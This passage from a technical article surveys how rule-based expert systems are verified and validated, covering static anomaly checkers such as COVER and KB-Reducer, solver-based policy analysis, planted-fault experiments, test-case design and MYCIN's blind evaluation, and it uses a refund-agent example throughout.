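| Integrity check | Looks up each condition and consequent in lists of inputs and conclusions | Conditions that nothing can satisfy, unusable consequents, unused inputs | In proportion to n |
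| Rule check | Compares rules in pairs | Duplicate, subsumed and conflicting pairs | In proportion to n² at most |
| Chain check | Traces chains of rules back to input sets | Redundancy and conflict across chains, missing rules | Exponentially with the length of the chains |

The amount of computation in the last tier depends more on how the rules are connected than on how many there are. If m rules can establish each conclusion and a chain is k rules long, the number of input sets COVER has to work out is roughly proportional to mᵏ. With ten rules for each conclusion, chains of three give about 1,000 sets and chains of six about a million. COVER then has to compare the sets with one another.

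Running the faster tiers first also makes the results easier to read. Preece and colleagues give the example of two conflicting rules, N → M and N → ¬M. If two other rules conclude N, the chain check reports the conflict once for each combination of chains, and in a large rule base one bad pair can produce a long list. The rule check reports the pair itself, and the user can correct it before starting the chain check.

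The refund agent passes the first two tiers. Every finding appears in some antecedent, R2 uses "faulty", and the shop has declared the other two conclusions final. The rule check compares the same pairs as CHECK. It can use the declaration that "refund" and "no_refund" exclude each other, but the definition of a conflicting pair in Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* still requires one antecedent to subsume the other. Only the chain check finds the redundancy and the conflict. COVER starts this check from conclusions that the user selects, and a rule that is redundant for those conclusions may be needed for another.

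COVER was also the first of these tools to look for missing rules across chains without trying every combination. It only combines findings that already occur together in a rule or chain, assuming that unrelated findings are unlikely to belong in a missing rule. It also tries small combinations first, and if one is not covered, it skips all the larger combinations that contain it. For a rule base with 144 rules and 49 parameters with three values each, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations. A full table would have had 3⁴⁹, or 2.4 × 10²³.

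Both shortcuts have drawbacks. In one of Preece and colleagues' examples, enrolled people without a degree are undergraduates, people with a degree who are not enrolled are staff, and people with a degree who teach are professors. COVER reports "does not teach" as a missing case because no rule has it as a condition. But an enrolled person without a degree who does not teach is an undergraduate, so the case is only partly missing. Preece and colleagues defend such short reports because the alternative is a very long list of specific cases.

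With the first shortcut, COVER would misreport the refund agent's gap, which is an undamaged item from an ordinary sale. No rule or chain combines damage with the type of sale, so COVER would never try {¬damaged, ¬final_sale}. It would report "not damaged" and "not a final sale" as two separate gaps, and the shop would have to work out that only the combination is a problem.

### Repairing the refund rules

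Suppose the shop confirms that a refund for damaged goods does not require a receipt. R3 is then just a leftover and can go. The shop also decides that it will take back damaged goods even from a final sale, so it adds an exception to R4:

- R1: damaged → faulty
- R2: faulty → refund
- R4: final_sale ∧ ¬damaged → no_refund

The label of "refund" is still {damaged}. The label of "no_refund" is now {final_sale, ¬damaged}. Each label has only one input set, so there is only one combination to check, and it contains both "damaged" and "¬damaged". No permissible input set can contain both, so the conflict is gone. Each of the three remaining rules is the only source of an input set in some label, so none of them is redundant.

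| Item | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged, final sale | refund and no_refund | refund |
| Damaged, ordinary sale | refund | refund |
| Undamaged, final sale | no_refund | no_refund |
| Undamaged, ordinary sale | None | None |

The table leaves out receipts because they don't affect the result. The gap in the last row remains because neither change was meant to fill it.

The shop could also remove the conflict by leaving R4 alone and changing R2 to faulty ∧ ¬final_sale → refund. Customers who bought faulty goods in a final sale would then get no refund. Both repairs pass every check in this section. The labels show which cases conflict, but the shop has to decide whether to refund these customers.

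The new R4 also depends on how the agent treats missing information. The calculation above assumes that somebody has established that the item is not damaged. Many engines treat a fact as false if nobody has supplied it. An agent using such an engine could refuse a refund before asking about damage and then have to reverse the refusal.

The repair also doesn't protect against later changes. Suppose the agent adds wrong_item → faulty after a few customers receive the wrong product. The label of "refund" grows to {damaged} and {wrong_item}. The second set is compatible with {final_sale, ¬damaged}, so an undamaged but wrong item from a final sale gets both answers. The shop could have avoided this by writing ¬faulty instead of ¬damaged in R4. KB-Reducer finds the label of a negated conclusion by negating the conclusion's label, so the label of ¬faulty would have changed from {¬damaged} to {¬damaged,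 ¬wrong_item} when the agent added its rule, and R4 would not have caused a conflict.

### Following the engine step by step

Labels and proofs treat rules as statements of logic, so they are unsuitable for rules that retract facts or depend on the order of firing. Model checking suits these rules better. A model checker takes a description of a system's states and the possible steps between them, and searches all the states the system can reach. If it finds a state that violates a stated property, it can show the steps that lead there.

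Pira, Zand Miralvand and Soltani (2014) use the model checker UPPAAL in *Verification of Confliction and Unreachability in Rule-Based Expert Systems with Model Checking*. They represent each proposition as true, false or unknown, and each rule as a step the system can take when the rule's antecedent holds. To test whether two rules conflict, they run two copies of the rule base and check whether one copy can reach the first rule while the other reaches the second. To test whether a rule can ever fire, they check whether any run reaches it.

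Pira and colleagues' example has five rules, and the search starts with one proposition, p₀, set to true and all the others unknown. UPPAAL reports that two of the rules conflict and that a third, which requires p₂ to be false, is unreachable. They conclude that the third rule must be removed. But it is unreachable only because the search starts with p₂ unknown. If p₂ were false at the start, the rule would fire at once. The same problem would arise with the refund agent, where a search starting from "damaged" alone would find no conflict and would report R4 as unreachable. To avoid this, the model has to let the search start from any permissible input set.

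That makes the search larger, and the study's estimate of its size is already too low. Pira and colleagues count (3 + m)² states for m rules, and they present this as a solution to the explosive growth that affects other model checkers. The formula counts the positions that the two copies can occupy but leaves out the values of the propositions. If each of n propositions has three possible values, there can be up to 3ⁿ combinations for every position.

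The method is still worth the effort where the order of the rules matters. In the W3C example of the Silver customer with a $2,000 cart, labels cannot express that the discount may cancel the promotion. A model checker can follow both orders and show the one that leaves the customer at Silver, but somebody first has to specify that this outcome is wrong. Preece considered the lack of such formal specifications a serious obstacle for methods that follow the engine's steps. Most of the systems researchers had verified this way by 1994 were toy problems such as noughts and crosses.

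### Asking a solver

The most developed current tools of this kind check access policies, which state who may do what with which data. Cedar, originally from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a language for writing such policies. A "permit" policy allows the requests that match its conditions, a "forbid" policy refuses them, and if both match, the request is refused. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) presents an open-source toolkit that translates policies into mathematical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that there are none.

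AWS lists four problems that the toolkit can find in a set of policies. Each problem exists when no request x satisfies a particular formula. In the table, P(x) means that a permit matches request x, and F(x) means that a forbid matches it.

| Problem | Formula that no request satisfies |
|---|---|
| Shadowed permit: another permit already allows everything it allows | P₁(x) ∧ ¬P₂(x) |
| Impossible conditions: the permit can never apply | P(x) |
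| Forbid override: a forbid refuses everything the permit allows | P(x) ∧ ¬F(x) |
| Complete denial: the policies refuse every request for some type of action | (P₁(x) ∨ … ∨ Pₙ(x)) ∧ ¬(F₁(x) ∨ … ∨ Fₖ(x)) |

The first two are subsumption and unfireable rules under other names. The solver needs no list of input sets, and if a permit is not shadowed, the solver can produce a request that shows the difference. The toolkit can also compare two versions of a policy set and report, for example, that each allows some requests that the other refuses. AWS also runs the analysis when someone attaches policies for AI agents to the gateway between the agents and their tools. The operation fails if the analysis finds conflicting or redundant policies.

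Cedar avoids two difficulties that slowed the older tools. Its policies do not form chains, because each one decides directly on the request without using another's result. And where KB-Reducer3 relied on guesses about arithmetic, Cedar's designers restricted the language so that the solver needs none. According to CNCF, the foundation that now hosts the project, the translation into logic is sound, complete and decidable, which means that the analysis gives no false alarms, misses nothing it is meant to find, and always finishes.

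This holds only if the translation is correct. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small mistakes in the translation can silently invalidate an analysis and that testing alone rarely reveals them. The Cedar team therefore writes a formal proof for each new analysis, and SymCert provides components for this work that have been proved correct in the proof language Lean. The older tools had no such safeguard. In the first version of KB-Reducer, the results of the redundancy check could depend on the order in which the program calculated the labels, and a later paper corrected this.

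To put the refund rules into Cedar, the shop would first have to merge the chained rules R1 and R2 into one permit for damaged goods. R3 would become a permit for damaged goods with a receipt, and R4 would become a forbid for final sales. The analysis would report R3 as shadowed, but it would not flag damaged goods from a final sale, because the forbid blocks only some of the refunds that the permit allows. Cedar resolves that conflict by refusing the refund, so the shop would turn away the customers it decided to repay in the repair above.

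## How well did static checks work on real systems?

The checking tools were meant for rule bases with hundreds of rules, many of which developers had already tested in other ways, rather than for four refund rules whose faults anyone can find by reading them. There is limited evidence of how well the tools worked on these larger systems. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (Preece, 2001) reviewed the five studies known at the time and found their results almost impossible to combine, partly because each used a different checker.

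### Faults in finished systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five rule bases that developers had tested and delivered to users. One was the NASA backpack prototype that Rushby and Crow studied. The others recommended adhesive tapes for 3M, planned patients' care for the UK health service, diagnosed faults in Bell Canada's equipment, and diagnosed neurological disorders. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* lists how many anomalies COVER found in four of the five. Size here means the number of rules and other declared items.

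| System | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA backpack | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 3M tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| UK care planning | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| Bell Canada faults | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

The care-planning system had by far the most anomalies, although Bell Canada's was more than twice its size. Only the care-planning system used variables heavily, and Preece and Shinghal think variables give rule writers more chances to make mistakes. The counts are incomplete, because the table omits a gap that Preece and Shinghal describe in Bell Canada's system.

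The table counts anomalies, only some of which were errors. One clear error was a NASA rule that required the backpack's automatic attitude hold to be off and its gyro to be on. These conditions could not occur together, so the rule never fired. The rule's author had typed "off" instead of "on".

Another error came from an unfinished change. The care-planning system had a rule that lucid patients have no problem with their mental state. Its developers later introduced the concept of an irrelevant assessment. One new rule made mental state irrelevant for lucid patients, and another said that irrelevant categories pose no problem. Together they made the old rule redundant, but it was still there. The concept of irrelevance also caused a conflict. One rule answered "no" to whether a homeless patient would be going home, while another marked every home-related question, including that one, as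 irrelevant for homeless patients.

Preece and Shinghal also counted how many anomalies of each type directly revealed an error. Anomalies frequently did, but three kinds were often harmless:

- Subsumed rules, when the engine was sure to try the more specific rule first. Bell Canada's system had such a pair, and its developers kept it because spelling out the exception would have made the rules more complicated.
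- Loops that the designers had put in on purpose.
- Missing rules for cases where the system had nothing to do. COVER reported a gap for a case in which no fuse had blown but someone had replaced the fuse. The system only asks about a replacement if a fuse has blown.

The integrity check was the most useful of COVER's three tiers and needed the least computation. It took only seconds and found many anomalies, which were very likely to be errors. Preece reports that it found the largest share of the faults in the systems surveyed.

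This is encouraging for agents that write their own rules, because they can easily invent a new name for something that already has one. A conflict check misses the refund agent's "reimburse" until someone declares the synonym, but the integrity check immediately reports it as a consequent that no rule uses and nobody has declared final.

Boeing used the third version of KB-Reducer on seven of its own systems and found a variety of faults. But AT&T, where Ginsberg wrote KB-Reducer, never used it operationally. Lockheed stopped developing EVA, partly because it was hard to move to other computers.

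### Experiments with planted faults

Field use shows what a checker finds but not what it misses, because nobody knows how many faults there were to begin with. Researchers can get around this by planting faults. In the most informative experiment of this kind, reported in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet used GIBUS, a system with 207 rules that supervised satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. Different people independently created three sets of plausible faults, 77 in total, without regard to what the tools could detect.

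The researchers then tried three tools on each faulty version. A consistency checker called SACCO looked for malformed, duplicate, subsumed and conflicting rules, and for loops. A simple completeness checker compared each attribute's role, such as input or final result, with its intended role. The third tool, SYCOJET, generated test cases, and the researchers compared the faulty version's results on them with those of the original GIBUS.

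| Type of fault | Planted | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Testing | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong symbolic value | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty antecedent | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Faulty consequent | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
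| Missing rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **77** | **30** | **26** | **25** | **55** |

The two static checkers together found 45 faults, or 58%. Testing alone found 25, including ten that both checkers had missed. Preece and colleagues recommend using all three tools and describe the overlap between them as quite small. This slightly understates the overlap, since more than one tool detected 24 of the 55 faults found, but each of the other 31 was detected by only one tool.

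The methods failed most clearly on wrong numbers. Neither static checker found any of the ten, and neither was designed to. Testing found only one, probably in part because SYCOJET did not aim its test cases at the limits mentioned in the rules.

The static checkers also took much less work than testing. For each faulty version, SACCO took 16 minutes of computer time, and a person needed two hours to trace its findings to faults. The completeness checker ran in a second, but interpreting its results took four hours because the symptoms were often far from their cause. Testing took about two days of computer time and two days of human work.

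These figures leave out some of the work that real use would require. The researchers also ran SACCO on the original GIBUS and dismissed any anomaly that appeared in both versions. A team without a correct version would have to investigate each of those false alarms. The completeness checker also took each attribute's intended role from the original, whereas experts would normally have to supply it.

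However, the experiment did not use all of SACCO's features. The tool could also search for conflicts across chains of rules, but this required experts to say which facts exclude each other. Two interviews of about four hours each had yielded little of this knowledge. The interviews took place so long after the system was built that the experts struggled to remember the details.

Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, at the American company SAIC, tested how much the tools help people by planting faults in two systems from the nuclear power industry and asking groups of developers and domain experts to find them. Some groups had only the rules to read. Others used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, or MetaCheck, a simulation of a more advanced tool. By Preece's account, the groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time, and reported half as many false ones. Groups with VERITE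 found 59% of the planted faults, and those with MetaCheck found 69%.

Those wrong identifications were mistakes made by people rather than harmless anomalies reported by a tool. If an automatic gate rejected every rule update with an anomaly, no person would separate the harmless anomalies from the errors. A gate that treated subsumption as an error, for example, would have rejected the pair of rules that Bell Canada's developers chose to keep.

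An experiment at the University of Minnesota was much less favourable to static checking. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. They introduced some faults in the specification, some in the design and some in the finished program. Preece gives the share of each that the methods found:

| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
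|---|---|---|---|
| Static check | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests based on the program's structure | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests based on its intended functions | 75% | 92% | 62% |

The static checker could only compare rules in pairs, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively. Preece therefore considers the study poor evidence about more capable checkers, or about larger systems where exhaustive testing is impossible. But some current agents have even fewer rules. KnowSelf's list for its simulated household, for example, has at most 24. If the possible inputs are also few, testing every case may be a better use of time than a sophisticated analysis of the rules. The refund agent has eight cases, so a program can test them all after every update.

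### The cost depends on the shape of the rules

KB-Reducer took 10 hours of processor time on a Lisp workstation to check a rule base with 570 rules, generating 35,000 input sets at about one per second. Preece considered this acceptable because nobody had to be present while the program ran. Such a long run would be less acceptable for an agent that changes its rules several times a day. Even at Boeing, where none of the seven systems came near the worst case, the developers found that the tool took a great deal of computation to run, and they wanted a way to recheck only part of a rule base.

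COVER's running times confirm that the number of rules is a poor guide to how long a check takes. Its chain check took minutes on the NASA, 3M and neurological systems, but only seconds on the care-planning system, which had more rules than any of those three. On Bell Canada's system it took hours. Preece and Shinghal explain the differences by the number of paths to trace, which is roughly bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. The care-planning system had about two conditions per rule and chains of two rules, which gives 4 paths. Bell Canada's had five conditions per rule and chains of the same length, which gives 25.

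The chains in all five systems were short. Preece and Shinghal suspected that this was true of most rule bases in practice, and questioned whether more research into faster chain checks was worthwhile. The GIBUS results suggest that it was. The longest chain in GIBUS had 14 rules, and SYCOJET took 19 and a half hours to calculate the labels for GIBUS, while KB-Reducer checked a system with far more rules in ten hours. The comparison is rough because the programs ran on different machines and GIBUS used variables. Preece and colleagues estimated that a newer workstation would have needed about an hour.

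### Could an agent's own rules reach the worst case?

A small rule base can become impossible to check long before it reaches the worst case of 3ⁿ input sets for n findings, because chains of rules quickly multiply the combinations. Ginsberg thought that people would rarely write enough rules to reach the worst case, but did not account for this growth.

If a lamp has 25 switches and flipping any one of them changes whether it is on, 98 rules can work out its state one switch at a time, with two rules for the first switch and four for each of the others. The label of "lamp on" has to list every combination with an odd number of switches up, which is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, input sets. None can be shortened, because the position of every switch matters. At KB-Reducer's pace, generating them would take more than six months. Modern computers are much faster, but with 40 switches the label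 has about 550 billion input sets, from only 158 rules.

The success of the older tools therefore depended more on how people wrote the rules, with short chains and few ways to reach each conclusion, than on the number of rules. An agent may not write rules this way. Human developers wrote all the rule bases in the studies above, so the studies offer no direct evidence on whether agents would.

An agent that learns from experience could easily keep adding ways to reach the same conclusion. Suppose the refund agent may approve a large refund only after establishing ten things, such as who the customer is and what condition the item is in. It has three rules for establishing each, and each rule depends on a different finding. With the approval rule, that makes 31 rules, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 input sets lead to approval. If the agent then learns one more way to establish each of the ten, each new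 rule may look reasonable on its own, but the total rises to 41 rules and 4¹⁰ input sets, or just over a million.

The problem is less worrying when rules go straight from a situation to an action, as many self-written rules do, because such rules form no chains. The list may also have a size limit, although limiting the number of rules does not by itself limit the input sets, as the lamp shows. A checker can also have its own limit on computation, like the one Lockheed set in a version of EVA for the US defence research agency DARPA. If the checker reaches that limit, it has to report that it did not finish, and whoever runs the agent should not count that as a pass. The integrity check and the pairwise check take little computation whatever the shape of the rules.

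### When no program can decide

Without variables, a check may take impossibly long, but it would eventually finish. That changes when rules have variables and can refer back to themselves. For example, the shop might let customers return a replacement if they could have returned the original item:

replaces(x, y) ∧ returnable(y) → returnable(x)

The original may itself have been a replacement, and so on for any number of exchanges, so no finite list of input sets covers every case. KB-Reducer would report the rule as a loop and stop there, even though the rule is sensible.

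In 1998 Levy and Rousset studied verification for Horn rules, which draw a single positive conclusion from their conditions, as the rule above does. They related verification to query containment, a problem from database theory. One query is contained in another if every answer to the first is also an answer to the second, whatever facts the database holds. A set of Horn rules can serve as a query, so a question about a rule base can be restated as one about containment.

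Barceló, Romero and Vardi, in *Does Query Evaluation Tractability Help Query Containment?*, describe how hard it is to check containment for queries in Datalog, a language of such rules. If both queries may be recursive, meaning that their rules may refer back to themselves, containment is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. If only the first query is recursive and the second is a finite list of fixed patterns, a program can always decide containment, but the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. That expression is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6.

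The search for conflicts can fall into the decidable case. The first query finds every case that would get both "refund" and "no_refund", and the second finds every case with a combination of findings that people have declared impermissible. If the first query is contained in the second, only impermissible inputs can cause a conflict, so the rule base has no conflict in the sense defined earlier.

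Completeness is harder to check. Levy and Rousset proved that whether a set of Horn rules is complete for its inputs is undecidable in general. For example, to check that every valid return gets an answer, somebody first has to define a valid return. Suppose a return is valid if the shop sold the item or if the item replaces one that was itself valid. That definition is recursive, and so are the rules that produce the answers. The check then has to establish that one recursive query is contained in another, which no program can do in every case.

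The problem disappears if people describe the valid cases with a finite list of patterns. A program can then turn each pattern into a sample case, run the rules on it and check whether they produce an answer. The problem also disappears if neither the rule base nor the definition of a valid case uses recursion. A checker can at least detect, with little extra computation, when an agent has added a recursive rule. COVER looked for loops during its integrity check, and Preece and Shinghal found that this made little difference to the running time.

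## How is a rule-based system validated?

The repaired refund rules contain no conflict and no redundant rule. Suppose the agent notices that customers who complain often get their money back in the end, and adds a rule:

- R6: complaint ∧ ¬final_sale → refund

The label of "refund" becomes {damaged} and {complaint, ¬final_sale}. The label of "no_refund" is still {final_sale, ¬damaged}, which contradicts both sets, so there is no conflict. R6 is the only source of {complaint, ¬final_sale}, so it is not redundant, and no other rule subsumes it. R6 also narrows the gap in the rules, because the rules now cover an undamaged item from an ordinary sale if the customer complains.

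But the answer is wrong. R6 pays anyone who complains about an ordinary purchase, including a customer who no longer likes the colour. No static check can detect this, because neither the rules nor the declarations contain the shop's policy on complaints. Finding the fault requires running the rules on cases and comparing the answers with a standard of what is right. The rules now use three findings, which makes eight cases, and R6 changes the result only when a customer complains about an undamaged item from an ordinary sale. A program can run all eight cases, but a person still has to judge the answers. In a larger system, somebody also has to choose which cases to run, because there are too many to run them all.

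### Choosing the cases

Real cases reflect the problems that come up in practice, and often somebody already knows the right answer. Preece mentions telecommunications, where logs of past sessions supply plenty of cases. In other fields real cases can be scarce, and they may not include the hard or unusual problems. The shop's old returns are a poor test of R6. If nobody recorded complaints before the agent wrote the rule, an engine that treats missing facts as false will never fire R6 on an old case, so every old case will pass.

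Synthetic cases can cover unusual situations, but experts must check that they are realistic and usually have to supply the answers. Preece favours a good cross-section of real cases, with synthetic ones to fill the gaps.

Test cases that the system should reject are as important as those it should approve. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes tests of a program that criticises physicians' prescriptions. For each patient profile, the developers wrote one case for every treatment that the guideline recommends and five cases with randomly chosen treatments that it does not recommend. A program that approved everything would pass the first group and fail the second. Similarly, R6 would pass any test that used only customers who deserve a refund.

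To limit the number of cases, testers divide the possible inputs into classes and try at least one case from each. Preece describes a method that combines two divisions. One groups cases that the system should treat alike under its requirements, and the other groups cases that it will treat alike under its rules. For example, R6 treats all complaints about ordinary purchases alike, but the shop's policy might separate a customer who received the wrong product from one who dislikes the colour. Combining the divisions then gives two classes, and testing a complaint about colour reveals the fault. A tester who looked only at the rules might try one complaint, about a wrong product, and conclude that R6 works.

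Even after a careful division into classes, testers can't be sure that one correct answer means the system handles the whole class correctly, because showing this would be as hard as proving the whole system correct. Preece therefore suggests designing each class to reveal a specific kind of error. *Automated Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations for Hereditary Cancer Risk* used 192 cases, each built to trigger a particular criterion in the guidelines, with at least one case per criterion. Such cases are good for finding a criterion that fails to apply when it should, but less suited to finding one that applies too often, which is the problem with R6.

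Testers can also choose cases that together exercise every path through the rules from findings to a conclusion. The labels that COVER and KB-Reducer calculate already provide suitable inputs. However, somebody would have to check the answer for each path, and there may be too many. MYCIN's rules branch about 5.5 ways at each step and its paths are about four steps long, which gives roughly 900 paths (5.5⁴). For parts of ONCOCIN's rule base, the minimum number of paths rose from 30 with 4 rules to 8,163 with 29.

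Making every rule fire at least once takes far fewer cases, but it is a weak test. In one of Preece's examples, a single finding sets off all five rules. Generating inputs automatically doesn't ensure good coverage either. *Automated Test Generation for Medical Rules Web Services* (2023) reports that tests generated by a tool called EvoMaster ran only about 19% of the lines of code in the Cancer Registry of Norway's rule engine.

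In the GIBUS experiment, testing mostly missed wrong numbers. Finding them requires test cases aimed at the limits in the rules. Miller published a method for generating such cases in 1990. It assumes that errors in a finished rule are usually small, such as "less than" instead of "at most". For each numerical condition, it tests the limit itself, a value just to either side, and an extreme value in each direction. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, the tests use 1, 29, 30, 31 and 300 days. If somebody has typed 20 by mistake, the tests are built around 20, so one uses 21 days, and the shop manager can see that the agent wrongly refuses the return. A rule with n such conditions needs up to 5ⁿ tests, or 3,125 for five conditions, so Miller also proposed versions with only three tests per condition, or one.

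No practical set of test cases will find every fault, so Miller recommends looking for the most harmful faults first. Experts start by listing actions that could hurt someone, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock without confirming that everyone inside is wearing a spacesuit. Failures of essential functions come next, followed by bad input such as typing errors. Help screens and other secondary functions can wait. For the refund agent, paying money that the shop does not owe would be near the top of the list. A tester would then work backwards from "refund" through every rule that concludes it and soon reach R6.

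### Ten planted errors in ONCOCIN

ScriptGen, one of the few test generators of that period that people used in practice, produced cases for ONCOCIN. Each case is a whole course of cancer treatment, typically with 20 values for each of 10 visits, so it is hard to write by hand and even harder to check. In *Validating the Knowledge Base of a Therapy Planning System*, Shwe, Tu and Fagan (1989) gave ScriptGen its own parallel model of the knowledge in ONCOCIN, because a generator that relied on ONCOCIN's rules could have tested only the situations those rules already covered. Preece adds that a parallel model should come from different experts, who are unlikely to have made the same mistakes.

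A user picks what to test, and ScriptGen generates plausible courses of treatment from a class of cases that should all get the same recommendations from ONCOCIN. Some of these test cases have random values, and others have values at the edge of the class. If ONCOCIN gives a different recommendation for a case at the edge, a number in a rule is probably slightly off, but if it does so for a random case, a rule is more likely to be missing or badly wrong. ScriptGen also notes the purpose of each test, which helps the experts judge ONCOCIN's answers.

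To find ScriptGen's limits, the researchers planted ten errors that an expert had suggested as likely. ScriptGen's cases revealed only five, even though the tool was built for this one system and had its own model of the subject. Ten errors are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

Preece concludes from the experiment that a static check should come before this kind of test, because redundant rules can hide errors. Suppose somebody accidentally deletes R2 from the original refund rules but leaves R3. A damaged item with a receipt still gets a refund through R3, so a test with that item passes, even though customers without a receipt now get nothing. If the shop had removed the redundant R3 first, the same test would have failed and revealed the loss of R2. A test can miss R6 in a similar way. If the test customer both complains and returns a damaged item, a refund is the right answer,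 and R1 and R2 would have produced it without R6.

### What is the right answer?

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Problem of Evaluation*, counted MYCIN's advice as correct if it agreed with experts who had the same information, even if MYCIN and the experts all turned out to be wrong. They chose not to judge the advice by later events, as some fields do, although a laboratory can often identify the bacteria that made a patient ill. MYCIN might recommend drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory might then find a fifth that no expert had expected. The advice would still have been good, given what anyone knew at the time. The patient's recovery is also a poor guide, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong one.

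A written policy can also serve as the standard. The prescription program's developers compared its answers with the medical guidelines, and so did not look for errors in the guidelines. If the refund policy is bad, a test against it shows only whether the agent follows it.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer to a case, but people know how the answers to two related cases should compare. Tests that use such relations are called metamorphic, and *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* recommends them where no other standard is available. The shop might state that a complaint must never change a decision by itself. A program could then run every case with and without a complaint and compare the results. With R6 in place, an undamaged item from an ordinary sale gets a refund in one run and no answer in the other. This difference shows that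 R6 is faulty without anyone having to decide beforehand whether the item deserves a refund, though someone has to think of the relation first.

When experts provide the standard, they can answer the cases themselves, and the system is scored on how well its answers match theirs. Alternatively, a separate panel can rate the answers of both the system and the experts without knowing who gave which. The second method takes more work, but it also measures how well the experts do.

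### Measuring agreement

A percentage of agreement can look impressive merely because one answer is very common. Suppose the agent and the shop manager each decide the same 100 returns:

| | Manager refunds | Manager refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds | 76 | 14 |
| Agent refuses | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 82 returns. But the manager refunds 80% of them and the agent 90%, so they would often agree even if each decided at random in those proportions. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

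κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p₀ is the observed share of agreements and p_c is the share expected by chance. By chance, both would grant a refund in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both would refuse in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so p_c is 0.74. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. An agent that refunded everything would agree with this manager in 80% of cases and have a kappa of 0.

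Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, though the shop may care more about the 14 unwarranted refunds than about the four unwarranted refusals. Weighted kappa can account for this difference. Neither version shows which rule caused a disagreement, so somebody still has to look at the individual cases.

For numerical answers, such as the size of a refund, Preece describes a test that calculates the average difference between the system's answers and the experts', with a margin of error. The system counts as valid if the resulting range includes zero. This criterion is weak when there are only a few test cases, because the range is then wide and may include zero even if the system is poor.

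### MYCIN's blind evaluation

The MYCIN team learned the value of a blind comparison from two earlier studies of patients with bacteria in the blood. In both, experts who knew they were judging a computer program approved about 75% of its advice. The team had hoped for at least 90% before anyone used MYCIN on patients. But it did not know how a human specialist would have scored, and there were signs that the experts judged a program more strictly than they would judge a colleague.

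*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) therefore compared MYCIN with people. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, including at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs for every case, based on the same written summaries that MYCIN's operators used. Adding MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received gave ten prescriptions for each case.

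Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The researchers had put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not tell the specialists that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist rating it considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
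|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% would have looked like a failure against the team's original target, but the faculty specialists averaged only 55.5%. With ten cases, the study supports the modest claim that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant, but the best specialist was only two ratings behind MYCIN, so the study does not show that MYCIN was better than that specialist.

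The three cases in which MYCIN failed to win over a majority of evaluators look more like differences of opinion than plain mistakes. In all three, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, while many evaluators preferred other drugs or a combination. In one of these cases, four of the eight evaluators had chosen penicillin alone themselves.

The evaluators were an unreliable standard. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that, on average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. Together, the evaluators accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. If each had accepted that share at random, two evaluators would have agreed in 0.535² + 0.465² = 50.2% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.18, not much better than chance.

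Such disagreement pulls everyone's score towards the middle, which makes it harder to tell good prescribers from poor ones, and it limits how high any score can go. In a later analysis, the evaluators' own treatments averaged 69.9% when judged by the other evaluators' ratings. Even that figure may be too high, because the evaluators could look at the ten prescriptions before choosing their treatments.

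### Faults that appeared in the field

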